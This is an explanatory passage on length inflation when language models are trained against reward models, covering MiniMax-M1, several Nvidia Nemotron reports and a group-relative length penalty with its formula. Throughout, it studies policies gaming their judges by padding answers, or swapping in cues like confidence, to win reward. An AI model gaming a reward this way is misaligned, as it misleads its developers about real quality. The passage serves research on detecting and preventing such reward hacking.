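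MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used generative reward models to train its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 in 2025, and these reward models preferred longer outputs to better, shorter ones. Before reinforcement learning began, MiniMax tried to fix this by training the reward models on answers of many lengths and quality levels, adding adversarial examples and changing the architecture. These steps, and the checks that went with them, often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning started.

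Throughout training, the developers then tracked whether the policy was writing longer outputs without solving more tasks or reasoning better, and recalibrated the judge as soon as they saw this happen. They also limited extreme rewards so that a very long answer couldn't earn an outsized score. MiniMax published no figures for how much length grew or how often it recalibrated the judge.

### Models, tasks or training time

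Responses have grown longer in training with both scalar and generative reward models, so the type of reward model doesn't by itself prevent length inflation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Skywork's 8B Llama model, the strongest scalar model on RM-Bench. The average response on a chat benchmark still doubled, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and length rose throughout training. Rescaling the rewards by relative length within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens.

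Nvidia saw output length grow rapidly when training with a generative judge, the 235B reasoning model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Most of the added length was in the policy's reasoning, which was not shown to the judge, so Nvidia's developers don't count it as reward hacking. They think the policy was using more computation to write better answers to prompts that didn't need it. Some of the growth under Skywork's model may also be longer reasoning, since Qwen3-8B reasons before answering too. A count of total tokens can't show whether the judge rewarded padding or the policy reasoned for longer.

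Nvidia's remedy compares lengths only among answers to the same prompt. For an answer of length $\ell_i$, the reward becomes

$$R_i=R_i^{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(w_i-\bar w),\qquad w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\bar w$ is the group's average and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The developers apply one such term to the reasoning and another to the final answer. If three answers have 200, 400 and 600 tokens, the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25, on a base scale that runs from about 1 to 5. Lengths of 200, 205 and 210 would produce the same adjustments, so the formula penalises trivial differences as heavily as large ones. A further bonus goes to the shortest answer if its quality score is in the group's top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy, according to Nvidia, but the report doesn't say whether another cue, such as confidence, took its place, as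 Lamparth and colleagues found with their length penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same adjustment and bonus.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), which describes a later and smaller Nvidia model, reports that final answers as well as reasoning grew considerably longer during training on a mix of chat, tool use and instruction following. The developers raised the length penalties on the generative judge's rewards and got the best results by tightening and loosening them in cycles. Because the run mixed several kinds of reward, the judge may not have caused all the growth.

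The way a generative judge is trained also affects the length of the policy's answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained the same policy for 100 steps with each of two 7B generative judges. One judge had learned from verdicts alone, and the other had also learned from human-written critiques. The policy trained with the second judge wrote shorter answers and still won more comparisons, by an average margin of 12.92% across four evaluating models. A generative model's resistance to length may therefore depend on what its training rewarded.

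The two accounts cover very different tasks. Echo-N1's policy wrote conversational replies, where a very long answer looks out of place, especially next to a reference reply. MiniMax used its judges for factual problems and open-ended requests such as creative writing, and its policy reasoned at length. A long answer to a difficult request can look thorough. Much like Echo-N1's method, MiniMax's compared answers with references on open-ended tasks and used three discrete rewards (−1, 0 and 1), so those two features can't be enough to prevent length bias.

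Training time is the hardest difference to rule out. WorldPM's answers grew longer early enough for a short run to expose the problem, but a run that looks stable may have stopped too soon. Raychev and colleagues' 4B policy improved for about 320 steps under its reasoning judge before the reference rating fell, so a run that ended at step 300 would have looked successful. The 100-step comparison of the two 7B judges may also have ended too soon. MiniMax's developers saw the bias reappear during training after they had tried to remove it, which fits a problem that takes time to develop. Echo-N1's stable run shows only that its judge resisted length for as long as the run lasted, on casual conversation and with a second reward that may have helped.
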